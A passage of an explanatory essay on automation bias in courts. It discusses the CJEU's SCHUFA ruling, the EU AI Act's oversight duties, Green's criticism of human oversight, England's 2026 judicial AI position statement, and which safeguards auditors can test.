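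In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the CJEU ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, according to the law firm Michalsons. The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) reports that the court relied on a German court's finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR* gives another of the court's reasons, that the ruling would close a gap. Without it, the agency would not have had to explain the score, because it had made no decision, and the bank generally could not have explained it.

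The ruling did not ban credit scores. The court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), says the law permits scoring only under certain conditions, and the German court still had to decide whether a national exemption applied.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that a score can count as the decision even if the bank employee has real power to decide otherwise. This is stricter than *Loomis*, where the sentencing judge's own account of his reasons was enough.

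SCHUFA concerned contracts, so it does not settle when a judge relies too heavily on a risk score, but its test of whether the decision-maker "draws strongly" on the score can be applied to the field evidence. The judge in Dane County rejected nearly half of the printout's recommendations for cash bail, so it is hard to argue that the judge drew strongly on it. Catalan prison staff rarely depart from RisCanvi's assessment, so they come much closer to meeting the test.

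However, as the Dane County figures showed, a high agreement rate does not prove dependence on the score. If a bank refuses 95 of 100 low-scoring applicants, its records don't show whether it would have refused 90 of them or only 40 without the score, based on their income and debts. A bank could also lower its agreement rate by approving a few low-scoring applicants at random, without considering anyone more carefully.

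### Awareness of automation bias in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets duties according to risk, and its high-risk category covers systems used in legal proceedings. Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 14 will require providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively and to enable those people to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU provision that explicitly mentions one.

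Article 26 separately requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For a tool used by judges, the deployer would normally be the court or the ministry that runs it.

The division of duties between providers and deployers does not match the causes of automation bias. A provider controls the interface and the instructions, while a court controls the caseload and the training. A warning in the manual does not help a judge with forty hearings in a morning, but Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will do little more than add one. They argue that Article 26 should be read together with Article 14, so that deployers also have to address the causes they control.

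Article 6 exempts some tools from these duties because they pose no significant risk. These include certain tools that are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review. Providers judge for themselves whether their tools qualify, and no authority checks this before the product goes on sale. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people can still rely too much on a tool designed only to support a decision. If the provider decides that the exemption applies, it also no longer has a duty to make users aware of that danger.

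Providers could also comply by making people distrust the system. Laux and Ruschemeier read the Act as treating a wrong rejection of AI advice as less serious than a wrong acceptance, which protects human autonomy but can hurt the people affected by the decision. For example, a bail judge who rejects a sound recommendation for release sends someone to jail.

### Whether anyone could enforce the awareness duty

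A person can be aware of automation bias and still be subject to it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because the Act requires effective oversight, evidence of automation bias could show that the provider or deployer had failed in its duty.

They see two obstacles to finding such evidence. First, a single bad decision is rarely enough to show bias, and re-creating the decision process as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Second, there is often no agreed right answer to compare a decision with. In their recruitment example, a provider defines fairness as selecting women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. An employer who picks three of ten women and four of ten men has a ratio of 75%, but may still consider the process fair. The difficulty is greater in court, where only another legal procedure can establish whether a decision was correct. They conclude that the most practical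 evidence is an expert's opinion on the working conditions, based on records such as the time spent on each decision.

The lack of a right answer in legal cases only partly limits tests of how well judges catch errors, because some errors do not depend on legal judgement. Citing a precedent that does not exist is an error whatever an appeal court thinks of the case. A regulator could therefore put such errors in test files and measure how often judges catch them.

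The number of decisions needed is manageable. Take the earlier example, in which judges were wrong in 30% of cases without advice and 50% with wrong advice. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of decisions in each condition is roughly

7.84 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.2² ≈ 90.

Eighteen judges could supply the 180 decisions by deciding ten short files each, though a tester would need more if each judge's decisions tended to be similar. The results would reveal almost nothing about any one judge. A judge who decided five files in each condition would make 1.5 errors on average without advice and 2.5 with wrong advice, and chance could easily produce that difference. A regulator could use the results to show that a court's arrangements produce automation bias, but a defendant could not use them to prove that the bias affected his case.

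Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that this kind of testing might be the "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers would impose the cost on every high-risk system. They propose that the technical standards being written for the Act refer to current research, perhaps with a checklist of causes and remedies. They add that, after SCHUFA, a court or company could satisfy Articles 14 and 26 of the Act and its decisions could still count as automated under the GDPR.

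### Green's criticism and three replies

All these rules are open to Green's criticism that people cannot reliably do what oversight policies require. He would first require an agency to prove that its planned oversight works.

Judges do reject advice, as the judge in Dane County did, but frequent overrides do not show that they reject the right recommendations. The Dane County trial did not show this either.

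Another objection is that Green sets a standard that courts without software could not meet. Nobody required bail judges to prove their accuracy before deciding cases, and delay harms people too. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports a backlog of 104,400 asylum appeals in the UK, nearly double the figure a year earlier. These are good reasons to compare a tool with existing practice instead of with perfection, but the comparison is still necessary, and a trial can make it by measuring judges with and without the tool at the same time.

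A third reply is that human oversight assigns responsibility, even when it fails to catch errors. Green fears that this only shifts blame to the employee who signed. That worry is weaker for a judge who can refuse a tool and whose decisions can be appealed than for one whose court gives her the tool, a large caseload and no time to read the files.

### The English judiciary's position

In October 2026 the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales published a general policy, the *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), to guide senior judges and officials on matters such as pilots and training. The statement complements the judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which sets out the risks of using AI and suggests ways to reduce them.

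The table summarises the main rules, which Scottish Legal News, in *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI*, describes in most detail.

| | Policy in England and Wales |
|---|---|
| Banned | AI may not determine the outcome of a case, or displace the judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. |
| Tested in pilots | Summaries, transcripts, redaction, accessible language, chronologies, document analysis and administrative tasks |
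| Requires verification | The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and remains fully accountable. |
| Approved tools | Only tools that keep data in the UK, have business-grade data protection and cannot access the web |
| Supervision | A steering group chaired by the lead judge for AI assesses each new product or use before it can go ahead. |

How long it takes to verify an output depends on what is being checked. Suppose a tool summarises a 300-page bundle of evidence in 60 statements, each with a page reference. At half a minute per statement, a judge can check them all in 30 minutes. To check whether the summary omitted anything important, she would have to read the whole bundle, which takes five hours at a minute a page. The rule means little unless judges know which of these checks it requires.

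Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, who issued the statement, used ChatGPT in 2023 to write part of a judgment, according to the legal news site Legal Cheek. He said that he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable one. That made the output easy to check, but a judge who asks for a summary because she has not had time to read the file lacks the knowledge to check it.

*Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) reports that the pilots examined how reliable the tools were and how much human checking they needed. This is closer to what Green asks for than simply stating that the judge is responsible. It would be closer still if the judiciary published how many errors judges missed in each pilot.

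### Where organising a case becomes deciding it

The ban on displacing a judge's reasoning is hard to apply to software that prepares the case for her. Eastern Eye describes how immigration tribunal judges are trained to use a restricted version of Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. They may use it to produce case outlines, timelines and lists of the issues in dispute, and to fill in decision templates from those lists, but not for analysis. HM Courts and Tribunals Service said that the tool is used mainly to transcribe decisions that judges dictate and plays no part in weighing evidence.

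But deciding which issues are in dispute is a form of analysis. If an asylum seeker says that he fears both the police and a local gang, and the list includes only the police, a template built from it has no section on the gang. A judge could approve every sentence in the draft without noticing the omission, which can affect the result even though the software has decided nothing.

Judges may also use the tool after writing a decision, to check whether it deals with all the evidence and arguments. This is safer because the judge has already reached her own view and goes back to the file if the tool warns of an omission. This use resembles the second opinion that Agudo and colleagues recommend.

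Dame Victoria Sharp, a senior English judge, fears a "gradual drift" in which courts adopt standard summaries and risk scores, and eventually standard decisions. In a lecture reported in The Justice Gap's *Senior judge warns of dangers of ‘gradual drift’ towards AI justice*, she said that judicial independence also requires freedom from hidden influences that shape an answer before the judge has finished reasoning. No experiment has yet measured such a drift across a court system. A ban on software that decides cases might not prevent it, because a judge would still sign every decision.

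### Which safeguards an auditor can test

Some guidelines mainly ask judges to have the right attitude. ComplexDiscovery's *Judges and AI* describes guidelines published by the Sedona Conference, which warn judges about automation bias and tell them to resist it. The New York courts' policy makes judges and staff responsible for their own work. PYMNTS reports that the courts did not immediately answer when Reuters asked how they would monitor compliance.

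Other safeguards leave evidence that an outsider can examine, though none of it is complete.

| Safeguard | What an auditor can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Written warnings | Whether the report contains them | Whether judges weigh the score differently |
| Independent reasons | Whether the file supports them | Whether the judge found them after seeing the score |
| Ban on AI deciding cases | Whether the software can issue decisions | How far its output shaped the judge's view |
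| Approved tools only | Logs from court computers | Use on private devices |
| Duty to verify | Which pages the judge opened, and for how long | Whether she read and understood them |
| Disclosure | Whether someone made a declaration | Whether it is true and complete |
| Override records | How often judges depart from advice, and for whom | What they would have decided without it |
| Planted errors | How many errors judges catch | How they behave when nobody is testing them |

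Logs are better evidence of careless review than of careful review. A judge who approves a 20-page draft 90 seconds after opening it has not read it properly, but one who keeps it open for half an hour may have read it or may have been doing something else.

When people disclose their use of AI, the other side knows where to look for errors. At the Caribbean Court of Justice, people who bring documents to court should disclose their use of AI if asked and explain how they confirmed its accuracy, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix C*. England's Civil Justice Council has proposed that expert witnesses declare any AI use that influenced the substance of their reports, with enough information for others to scrutinise it. Judges' own use of AI was outside the council's remit, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026). A similar declaration by judges would help a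 losing party decide what to check, but judges can declare only the AI use they know about, and Judges Neals and Wingate both blamed AI use by their staff.

Override records are more useful with a benchmark. Wisconsin's corrections department, quoted in *Loomis*, expects its staff to disagree with tools such as COMPAS in about 10% of cases. At that rate, an officer who made 200 assessments would disagree about 20 times. If she disagreed only three times, a supervisor would have good reason to look at her files. But a fixed target would be a mistake, because staff could meet it by overriding cases at random.

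Planting errors in test files is the most direct way to test whether a person can correct the software. But judges who know they are working on test files may check more carefully than usual, so the results are likely to be a best case. If judges miss a tool's errors even then, the tool is not ready for use. In England, the steering group could make such a test a condition of approving a tool. The group would also have to protect judicial independence, for example by publishing results for each tool and court but not for individual judges.
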